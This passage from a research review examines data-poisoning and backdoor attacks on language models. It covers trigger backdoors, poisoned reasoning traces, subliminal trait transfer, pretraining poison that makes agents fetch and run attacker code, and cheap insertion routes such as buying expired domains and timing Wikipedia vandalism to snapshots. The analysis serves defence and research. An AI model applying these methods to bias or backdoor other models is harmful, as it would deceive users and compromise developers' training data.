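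The search also favours tokens that push the model towards the attacker's chosen answer even before it is trained on poisoned data. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the trigger itself, as in an ordinary attack on a finished model, rather than from the poisoned training. Qiang and colleagues report that computed triggers carried over between models of the same family, so an attacker might not need the victim's exact weights. They also describe their method as more effective than that of Wan and colleagues, but the table does not compare the two.

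In all these tests, the model chooses from a short list of labels. Computing a single trigger word doesn't obviously help an attacker who wants to put a political slant in the model's essays and advice.

### Ten ordinary-looking examples

More recent work has moved towards open-ended writing and mostly stopped using gradients. In *PoisonForge*, the attacker adds ten examples of one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title, to 1,000 clean examples of other tasks. Each poisoned answer mentions something the attacker has chosen, such as a particular country. The attack needs no trigger because the task itself brings out the behaviour. GPT-4o writes the answers, another model scores how natural they sound, and the attacker keeps the best of up to three attempts, none of which requires the victim model's weights.

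The benchmark covers 16 versions of the attack. They differ in the subject (a year, an animal, a place or a person's name), whether the attacker wants one fixed word or anything in the category, and whether each poisoned answer contains the attacker's content once or five times. The table gives the share of new poems that included this content.

| Model | Average over 16 versions | Best version |
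|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.4% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.6% | 81.5% |
| Qwen-2-3B | 30.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 33.7% | 84.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 46.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.8% | 70.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 32.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2-14B | 52.2% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2-32B | 47.6% | 91.0% |

The average success rate was 38.8% for poems, 22.0% for expanding a short summary into a story, and 12.3% for writing a story around given facts. Tasks that leave the writer more freedom were easier to poison. The content almost never appeared in unrelated tasks. Some poems would mention birds or another animal even without the poison, so the figures for animals probably include a few unrelated cases.

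The wording of the examples mattered much more than the size of the model. When the target was a fixed word, mentioning it five times per answer instead of once raised the average from 26.0% to 57.7%. When any member of a category counted, five mentions produced 77.9% for years but only 12.7% for people's names. From ten examples with seven different years, the models learned to include years in general, and most of the years they wrote had not appeared in the poisoned examples. With names, they mainly repeated the few they had seen.

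Attack success was easier to predict in *PoisonForge* than in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Given only the length of the task's input and output, the rough size of the model and the design of the poison, a simple classifier usually predicted whether success would be high, medium or low. On two tasks left out of its training, it was right 83% and 75% of the time. An attacker could make much the same prediction without access to the victim's model.

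That forecast would still depend on how the victim trains. The main results used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In a comparison on three models, the attack's average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when all the weights were trained. *PoisonForge* attributes the gap to the poison's signal being diluted over many more weights. But the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, so each training step could change the trained weights more. Wan and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced their attack's success from 92.8% to 29.9%, so this difference could account for part of the gap. Either way, ten plain examples are a serious threat to someone who uses LoRA on downloaded data, but much less of one to a developer who trains all the weights at a low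 learning rate.

### Poisoned reasoning with correct answers

Many developers now train models on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that leads to an answer. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered only these traces and left the questions and correct final answers unchanged. The attacker publishes the dataset and waits for someone to use it.

This attacker must know that the victim will train a model to imitate reasoning traces, and what such traces normally look like. The attacker doesn't need to know anything else, including the victim's weights, architecture, training settings or plans for later training. The attacker chooses a subject on which to bias the model, uses an existing reasoning model to write the biased reasoning, and uses another model to blend it into the traces.

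The main tests used Qwen2.5-14B and 1,000 traces, ten of them poisoned. The test on code used 20,000, with 200 poisoned. Before training, the model showed none of these behaviours.

| Attacker's goal | Subject of the poisoned examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a fictional chemistry textbook | Organic chemistry | 79% |
| Teach a false idea about a chemical concept | Organic chemistry | 43% |
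| Recommend a particular privacy service | Organic chemistry | 69% |
| Exaggerate how anonymous such services make users | Organic chemistry | 22% |
| Use an unverified code library in web-scraping programs | Various programming tasks | 98% |

Products were easier to promote than false ideas, probably because the model already had correct information that contradicted the false ideas. The results for privacy services are the most surprising, since none of the training questions were about that subject. However, the altered chemistry traces mentioned the service, often through an analogy with protecting research data, so the brand did appear in a favourable setting in the training data.

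The poisoned models also scored at least 10 percentage points higher than the original model on a standard mathematics test, because the rest of the dataset contained good reasoning. This improvement makes the dataset attractive to download, which helps an attacker who has no other way into a developer's training data.

Further fine-tuning on clean examples reduced the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. To test preference training, Chaudhari and colleagues used a smaller model, with 3 billion weights, and DPO on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The success rate fell from 60% to 56% after one pass over the data and to 51% after two. The second pass also cut the model's score on the mathematics test from 61.8% to 51.2%, so the training was damaging useful abilities.

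### What later preference training removes

Preference training almost completely removed a different kind of poison. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests when an ordinary sentence followed them. The attacker did not optimise the sentence and chose the examples to poison at random. The instruction data contained 4,500 refusals of harmful requests and 20,000 general examples. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) gave the attack a success rate above 90%. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, then brought that rate close to zero in all four models tested.

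The content of the preference data probably explains most of the contrast with *Thought-Transfer*. Sanderson and colleagues used Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, which train a model directly against the behaviour the attacker had planted. The mathematical pairs in *Thought-Transfer* had nothing to do with textbooks. If this is right, ordinary safety training should offer little protection against a bias towards a brand or a political party, unless some of the preference pairs concern it.

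An attacker can also poison both stages. The next table gives results for the smallest model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights, after DPO.

| Refusals poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and fourth rows as having the same total budget of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Half a per cent of the refusals is only about 23 examples. If the preference set had about 42,500 pairs, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, poisoning both stages took around 450 items and poisoning only the preferences took around 640. The benefit of splitting the poison is therefore somewhat larger than the equal percentages suggest.

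Combining poisoned refusals with poisoned preference pairs mattered more with PPO. Neither the refusals nor poisoning 5% of the pairs had much effect alone, but together they succeeded on the larger models, though not on the smallest. Rando and Tramèr had found that poisoning about 5% of the pairs was sufficient, so the result evidently depends on details of the training. The clean preference data seems to have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, and a modest amount of poison at the later stage brought it back.

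None of this requires knowledge of the model's weights, but the attacker must know or guess that one developer will use both datasets, and must get the same trigger into each. When two attackers worked separately with different triggers, the later trigger dominated. After DPO, the trigger in the preference data made answers far more harmful, while the one in the instruction data had only a slight effect. Coordination and access to a second dataset may have made a better-chosen trigger unnecessary.

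### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Knowing the model matters most in subliminal learning, where a model passes on a trait through data that has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the lists. The student also came to prefer owls. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls* that this worked when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

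Dubiński and colleagues found the same limit when passing a skill from one model to another. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in phrases and collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. They then trained a second copy of the original Qwen model on those answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Nemotron, a model from another family, stayed at about 9.5% after training on answers from a letter-counting Qwen model. Training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

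*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) explains why the base model matters. A neural network contains many meaningless, accidental connections. In one model, for example, a liking for owls might make the number 412 slightly more likely. A student that starts from the same weights has the same connections, so when training makes it write 412 more often, part of the easiest adjustment may also make it like owls. In a model that starts from different weights, 412 has no link to owls, so the same training does not have this effect.

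To test whether meaningful associations carried the trait, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If they did, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the change in the student's preferences was 1.9 times as large for a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large for a Llama model. Hadley and Gultepe say this does not prove that accidental structure is the only cause. The noise could also have made the models' preferences easier to change in general.

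The attacker needs to know which base model the victim will use and be able to run it. An outsider could often meet both conditions when a company fine-tunes an open model. Telling the model to love owls is enough to turn it into a teacher, so the attack requires no gradients and little skill. Its advantage is that a reviewer who reads the data finds nothing suspicious.

This method requires far more poisoned data than the attacks with plain text, however. In these experiments, the student's entire training set came from the teacher, whereas the plain-text attacks needed to poison only about 1% of the training set. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor that made a model answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on 90,000 lists of numbers, the student answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, but it had trained on the teacher's probabilities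 for each token as well as the text. A poisoned dataset normally contains only text. With text alone, the student needed 4.5 million lists and answered in French 8.5% of the time at the end of training, down from 17.0% shortly before.

### Where computing the poison has paid off

Gradients were clearly worth computing in one setting, the classification tasks on Flan-T5, where most simple attacks failed. The ranking formula of Wan and colleagues also helped their poisoned examples affect unfamiliar tasks, although someone reading carefully might be able to choose such examples without it. On Llama 2, and on ordinary sentiment tasks for T5, an attacker could do as well or better without any calculation.

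The experiments closest to political or commercial bias leave open whether optimised examples work better than plainly written ones. Shu and colleagues and *PoisonForge* compared different ways of writing the poison, Chaudhari and colleagues compared two ways of blending it into reasoning, and Sanderson and colleagues varied the amount at each stage. None tested an attacker who used the victim's weights to choose the examples. In the easiest cases, plain examples succeeded so often that optimisation could add little. They did poorly with long answers, false ideas and models whose weights are all trained, so optimisation might add much more there.

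As with preference data, an attacker who has the base model can test plainly written poison in advance. One LoRA run in *PoisonForge* took only about 30 minutes on a single processor, and success rates ranged from almost zero to over 90% depending on the wording and the target. Such trials might therefore improve an attack more than optimising the poison with gradients would.

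## Pretraining data: attackers who know nothing about the training run

An attacker who wants to poison a small fine-tuning run on an open model can test the attack beforehand in half an hour on one processor. Testing an attack on pretraining requires pretraining a model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), pretraining a model with only 4 billion weights took four and a half days on 16 high-end processors.

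Outsiders also know less about pretraining than about later stages. When someone publishes a page, the developer whose crawler will copy it may not yet have chosen an architecture, a data mixture or a conversation format. Researchers therefore tend to study attackers with the least knowledge, who know only that somebody will collect text from the web. The experiments assume that the poisoned documents get into the corpus, which is a separate obstacle for an attacker.

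### Which planted behaviours survived alignment training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether such poison persists in the finished chatbot. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to be helpful and harmless, first with example answers and then with DPO. They assumed an attacker who did not know the architecture or the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and could not control later training or where the poison landed in the corpus.

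The attacker still had to guess that the model would become a chatbot, because the poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. Developers mark the turns of a chat with a fixed format called a chat template. Zhang and colleagues used the public templates of five other models, none of which matched the target model's.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed | Result after alignment training |
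|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Survived; above 1 billion weights, it leaked more than a hand-written attack on a clean model |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product or one false fact in a comparison | No | Survived as a consistent shift |

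The third attack probably failed because later safety training worked directly against it, as happened with the instruction-data backdoor of Sanderson and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful requests in the poison from the same Anthropic dataset that they used for safety training, whereas the other three behaviours had no counterpart in the alignment data. Although the third attack failed, its trigger often made the model's answers incoherent.

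Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of poison only for the gibberish attack, their strongest. It worked about as well at 0.01% of the pretraining data as at 0.1%, and still clearly worked at 0.001%, or a million tokens. The other attacks may need much more poison.

### 250 documents at every size

Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, but developers normally train larger models on more. If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the corpus, larger models should be harder to attack because they require more poisoned text. At 0.1%, a trillion-token corpus requires a billion poisoned tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers do need a fixed share.

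The researchers pretrained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model size and corpus size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus, and did every run three times with different random starting values, for a total of 72 models.

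The planted behaviour was again gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. An attacker can write such documents without knowing the victim model's weights or architecture.

Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which describes how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −average of ln p )

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token in turn. If every token has a probability of 10%, the perplexity is 10, and if every token has a probability of 1%, it is 100. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably worse.

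The increase exceeded 200 at every size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

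The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the results. Anthropic, which took part in the work, notes that the pattern was especially clear with 500 poisoned documents, where most models' results fell within each other's error bars.

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. Their gibberish attack clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the threshold lay between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000. Both sets of experiments suggest that a few hundred thousand tokens are enough to plant this behaviour in models of these sizes.

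One plausible reason is that the clean text never contains the trigger. Each poisoned document strengthens the link between the trigger and the gibberish, and no clean document trains the model to follow the trigger with something else. Adding more clean text therefore does little to weaken the link.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attacker wanted the model to refuse harmful requests as usual but comply when a trigger followed them. The researchers varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service without access to its weights.

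However, the clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless requests. The researchers kept the number of harmful requests with proper refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor is hard to dilute with unrelated material, as Hillel and colleagues found with unrelated user feedback. It did not test the effect of adding many more refusals.

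### What the fixed number leaves out

Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour that requires no understanding of the prompt. To test a more specific behaviour, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

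When they then trained the poisoned models on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier training, but they had too few runs to explain the differences. The clean training lasted at least 1,700 steps, only about 1% of Pythia's full pretraining.

The main experiments scattered the 250 poisoned documents evenly through the pretraining data, so the models were still training on poisoned text shortly before the end of pretraining. A developer who finishes pretraining with a long phase of carefully selected text might weaken the backdoor considerably. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how poison would fare in such a phase.

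Developers also often train small models for much longer than the rule of thumb suggests. Zhang and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full dataset. The full dataset would give their largest model nearly 300 tokens per weight, whereas Souly and colleagues used at most 40 per weight.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic alignment training, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a finished product. Their main attack seems likely to survive, because gibberish output survived in the models of Zhang and colleagues, but that result gives much less reason to expect the other attacks to survive. The finding is therefore strong evidence that an attacker who knows nothing about the training run can plant a backdoor with a few hundred documents, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents would bias a model.

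### Showing a behaviour and stating a rule

Hu and colleagues tried to produce a more complicated behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared.

The attacker again knew almost nothing about the model. Hu and colleagues listed the architecture, tokenizer, clean data mixture, training settings, chat template and the agent's tools as unknown to the attacker. They assumed only that the poison would enter the corpus at random positions.

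They compared two kinds of poison. The first demonstrates the behaviour in a fake transcript where a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds with the harmful command. The second, which they call declaration-based, states a rule in ordinary prose. For example, a technical note might mention in passing that a certain command is the correct response in a certain situation.

A demonstration works best if it looks like the conversations the model will have once deployed. The attacker has to guess the format of those conversations, and the developer may change it after pretraining or invent a new one. Hu and colleagues used 32 public templates and deliberately left out the one the victim would use. A stated rule does not depend on the format in this way. If the model learns the rule as a fact, later training can teach it conversation formats and tool use without contradicting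 the rule, and the model may then apply the rule in the new setting.

After all the clean training, the stated rules were far more effective. The table shows how often the attack worked at least once in 32 tries with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned.

| Trigger | Model size | Demonstrations | Stated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion weights | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 0.3% | 51.9% |
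| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 3.2% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.0% | 10.5% |

Stating the rules in plain prose worked better than writing demonstrations that imitated an unknown system. The explanation in terms of learned facts is a hypothesis. Hu and colleagues wrote the rules in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so the greater variety could also explain the difference. The experiment did not test demonstrations written in the victim's actual template, a comparison that would show how much the missing knowledge weakens the attack.

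The attack was also stronger on larger models. Hu and colleagues expect it to be at least as serious for much larger commercial models, though they could not test any.

### One success in 32 tries

The ordinary-string trigger was a type of file path that would occur naturally on the victim's computers, so the attacker would not have to plant anything after the model was released. The rare-string trigger was a sequence of characters that ordinary text does not contain, so the attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent would read it.

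For both success rates in the last table, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 tries produced the harmful command. For the model with 4 billion weights, the single-try rates were 50.9% with the ordinary string and 1.8% with the rare one.

If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be 1 − 0.982³², or about 44%, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The rare string therefore had no effect on most prompts, but worked roughly once in six tries on the few where it worked at all.

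Hu and colleagues argue for counting an attack as successful if any of several tries works, because an agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to take over the computer only once. That is reasonable for this attack, but biasing a model's opinions requires the effect to appear in a large share of ordinary conversations, so the single-try figures are the better guide to that risk.

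The gap between the two triggers' rates (50.9% and 1.8%) may come partly from the different tasks used to test them. The researchers tested the ordinary string in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is natural. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, such as listing files, and excluded requests to download or install anything. Models without poison never issued the harmful command on either set of tasks, so the poison was the cause in both cases.

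In an ordinary-string attack, the attacker must also know what the target's file paths look like, or at least what they are likely to contain. An employee or supplier might know this without knowing anything about language models.

### Half a million documents

Poisoning 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens takes 100 million tokens. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of the corpus, so they averaged about 200 tokens each. At that length, the full attack required about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write them on 10,000 technical topics.

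The attack therefore takes a lot of effort, even though it requires little knowledge. A person could not write this much by hand, and publishing half a million different pages without attracting attention would be a substantial operation. Smaller amounts had much weaker effects. Each row below is a single run, measured after all the clean training.

| Model size | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Any of 32 tries | Single try |
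|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | Rare | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | Rare | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary | 250 | 0.0% | 0.00% |

With 2,500 documents, the attack on the largest model worked on 14 of 1,000 prompts, and only when it had 32 tries at each. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the backdoor persisted even at this level, and they are right, because the model never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But a success rate of 0.07% per try would be of little use to most attackers. The attack never worked in the five runs with 250 documents, which covered three model sizes.

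The results also vary a great deal from run to run. The 4-billion-weight model did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. The smaller model, trained on a smaller corpus, did far better with 50,000 documents than it did on average with 500,000. Even at the full dose, three runs of the largest model that differed only in their random starting values gave rates for the rare string ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%. An attacker without access to the training run could not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

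This attack and that of Souly and colleagues used similar amounts of text, although this one used ten times as many documents. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, and the 2,500 shorter ones here contained about 500,000. Their attack reliably produced gibberish, while this one almost never produced a specific command. The models, corpora and later training also differed, but the comparison suggests that the amount of poison needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

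### What optimising the poison adds

An attacker with more knowledge can compute the poison instead of writing it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) does this to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and adds poison that teaches the model to link them. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the data.

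The method uses a surrogate model in three steps:

1. The owner computes the gradient that would result from training the surrogate directly on the secret, which shows how the weights would have to change to learn it.
2. An optimisation then searches for other text that would change the weights in nearly the same direction. Since a token cannot change gradually, the search works with weighted mixtures of tokens and converts them into real tokens at the end.
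3. The owner scatters copies of the resulting text through the dataset before publishing it.

The search measures how closely the two gradients match in direction by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, in a model with only two weights, a secret gradient of (3, 4) and a poison gradient of (6, 8) have a cosine of 1. A training step on the poison would move the weights in the same direction as a step on the secret, but twice as far, because its gradient is twice as long.

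The victim's model starts from different random values, so the owner does not need its weights. In an earlier version of the work, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) assumed that the owner knew the victim's architecture and tokenizer. The 2026 version requires only that the victim use some form of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It also reports a test with a different tokenizer, although its limitations section still lists the tokenizer as something the owner knows.

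The poison carried over between models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights, and larger surrogates produced more effective poison. The 360-million-weight model placed 80% of the secret response's tokens among its 20 most probable choices when the tokenizers matched, and 59% when they differed. Chance would give about 0.04%, since the vocabulary has 49,136 tokens.

This is excellent evidence that a model trained on the data. But it gives an attacker much less control than the other attacks do, because a token can be among the 20 most probable choices and still hardly ever appear in the model's output.

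Inserting the secret directly was still the most effective way to teach it to the model, but optimisation let the owner hide it. A developer who searches the corpus for the secret text will not find it, and a filter that stops the model from repeating its training data word for word will not catch it. Among the methods that hide the secret this way, the optimised poison was much more efficient than a hand-made alternative that scattered pairs of the secret's tokens through random text.

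The poison was only partly concealed, because it was garbled and a standard quality filter flagged all of it. A sample in the 2025 version also repeats several words from the secret. This overlap may help explain why the poison works on models with different starting weights, whereas the traits hidden in subliminal learning did not carry over to a different base model.

Acquiring this knowledge takes a lot of computation, because the owner has to train a surrogate from scratch and then run the optimisation. The experiments took about 2,000 hours of processor time in total, for models that are very small by current standards. An attacker with those resources could instead generate a great deal of ordinary prose. Bouaziz and colleagues suggest that malicious actors could use the method to plant biases, but their experiments used only random tokens, so they don't show whether a computed poison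 would change a model's opinions more efficiently than written arguments.

### Products and facts without a trigger

Researchers have run fewer experiments on biases without a trigger, but the fourth attack by Zhang and colleagues is one example. They chose 50 pairs of rival products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. For the factual comparisons, they always promoted the false answer. They had GPT-4o write 50 questions for each pair, used 40 in the poisoned data, and kept 10 for testing.

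After alignment training, the poisoned models consistently leaned towards the attacker's side on questions they had not seen, even for facts that the clean text in the corpus would have contradicted.

But the poison was very concentrated. If Zhang and colleagues divided their 100 million poisoned tokens evenly, each comparison received about a million, or 25,000 for each of its 40 questions. A short question and a one-sentence answer take perhaps 50 tokens, so the training data would have contained each exchange several hundred times. They did not try a smaller amount for this attack.

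Zhang and colleagues' measure was also lenient. They checked which of two prepared answers, one for each side, the model gave the higher probability. The attacks that Hillel and colleagues made with users' votes often succeeded on a similar test while hardly changing what the model wrote. A sample answer from Zhang and colleagues' largest model is some evidence of a stronger effect. The model wrote in its own words that Texas is smaller than California and gave false areas for both, but the paper does not report how often this happened.

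### False medical information

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that replaced a small part of The Pile, a widely used public corpus, with ordinary-looking medical misinformation written by a language model. Replacing just 0.001% of the tokens made the trained models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models.

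Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that poisoning a million of 100 billion training tokens with about 2,000 articles on vaccines led to 4.8% more harmful content. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning, and that the harm spread to medical subjects the attackers had not targeted. The 4.8% increase is more informative than the 7% error rate, because a small model trained on clean text also makes medical mistakes.

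This effect is much smaller than the near-total success of the gibberish backdoor, although the attack used more than twice as much poison. The effect is also closer to what a real campaign might achieve. An attacker who wants to discourage vaccination would benefit from a small shift among many users, even if some answers stayed correct.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. Generating them would cost less than $100. Both the number of articles and the corpus are 20 times as large as in their experiment, so they assumed that the attacker must supply a constant share of the training data. If the finding of Souly and colleagues applied to misinformation, the 2,000 articles from that experiment would still be enough.

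### Whether a fixed number could bias opinions

There is good reason to doubt that it applies, because clean text never contradicts a secret trigger but contains a lot about vaccines, political parties and well-known brands.

Suppose one document in 10,000 discusses a subject, and an attacker adds 250 slanted ones. A corpus of 10 million documents already has 1,000 other documents on the subject, so the attacker has written 20% of the text about it. A corpus of 200 million has 20,000, so the attacker's share falls to about 1.2%. For a secret trigger, the attacker's documents are 100% of the relevant text in both cases.

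If a model's opinions roughly reflect the balance of its training text, the amount of poison an attacker needs grows with the amount of honest text on the subject, not with the size of the whole corpus. Subjects with little written about them, such as a new product, a local politician or a minor company, would then be the most exposed. A few hundred documents might be enough for these, while changing a model's view of a major political party could take a great many. The successful attacks on well-known facts are consistent with this, because Zhang and colleagues used a large amount of poison for each one.

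This is only an argument, and some things count against it. Models may give more weight to documents that state a view clearly and consistently than to the scattered, mixed remarks that make up most honest text. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset some of the dilution.

Direct evidence on political bias mostly comes from later stages of training. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) experimented on 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and some of its tests used politically one-sided text. According to Souly and colleagues, it concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. But Zhang and colleagues point out that it only approximated pretraining, by fine-tuning finished models with LoRA. Fine-tuning on a small dataset gives each example far more influence than it would have among billions of web pages.

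Zhang and colleagues, like Alber and colleagues, poisoned pretraining text to plant particular preferences and false claims. None of these experiments gave a pretrained model a general political or moral outlook and then checked whether it survived alignment training. Hu and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could plant a behaviour as durably when it cannot be reduced to a memorised string. Their results with stated rules suggest that well-written prose might be the best way to do this, and an attacker could write it without knowing anything about the model.

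Researchers could test the argument about dilution with a fairly simple experiment. They could add the same number of slanted documents to corpora of several sizes, as Souly and colleagues did with gibberish, and compare a subject the web covers heavily with one it barely mentions.

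## Getting poisoned data into a real training set, and what it costs

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider has to get it there first, which requires knowing which websites a developer copies, when it copies them, and what its filters discard. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that hundreds of papers assume an attacker can do this. They found two ways a relatively unskilled attacker with little money could.

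### Buying expired domains

Some datasets are too large, or raise too many copyright problems, to distribute as files. Their publishers release a list of web addresses instead, and each user downloads the content. Most of the lists that Carlini and colleagues studied pair image addresses with captions, and developers use them to train models that connect pictures with text.

The content at a web address can change after the publisher has checked it. Domain names are leased, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and decide what the old addresses return. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, about 40,800 images, for at most $60 a year, or roughly 0.15 cents per image. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05%, or about 204,000 images.

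Older lists contain more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker with less than $1,000 could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images. People also keep downloading the old lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, returned error messages instead of images, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

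The experiments used a private copy of LAION-400M. The attacker could change only the images, not the captions, and the necessary domains would have cost $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) changed how the trained model classified a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, replacing the same number of images made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The attacker needs to know only the published list.

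The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash no longer matches. By the 2024 version of the paper, six of the datasets had published hashes, and Carlini and colleagues had added an option to check them to the most popular download program. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. The check also rejects images that have changed for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures. A developer who required a match would lose more than 60% of the images still available.

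This route matters less for ordinary text. Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the web text in pretraining, stores copies of pages, so a later change of owner does not affect what it has already collected.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and offers complete snapshots twice a month. Editors undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes, but a snapshot keeps any vandalism present when the article is copied, even if an editor removes it from the live site soon afterwards.

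Wikipedia articles were copied into each snapshot in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. In their records, about a third of the repairs to damaged articles took longer than an hour. They calculated from the public edit history, without editing anything themselves, that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would have ended up in a snapshot.

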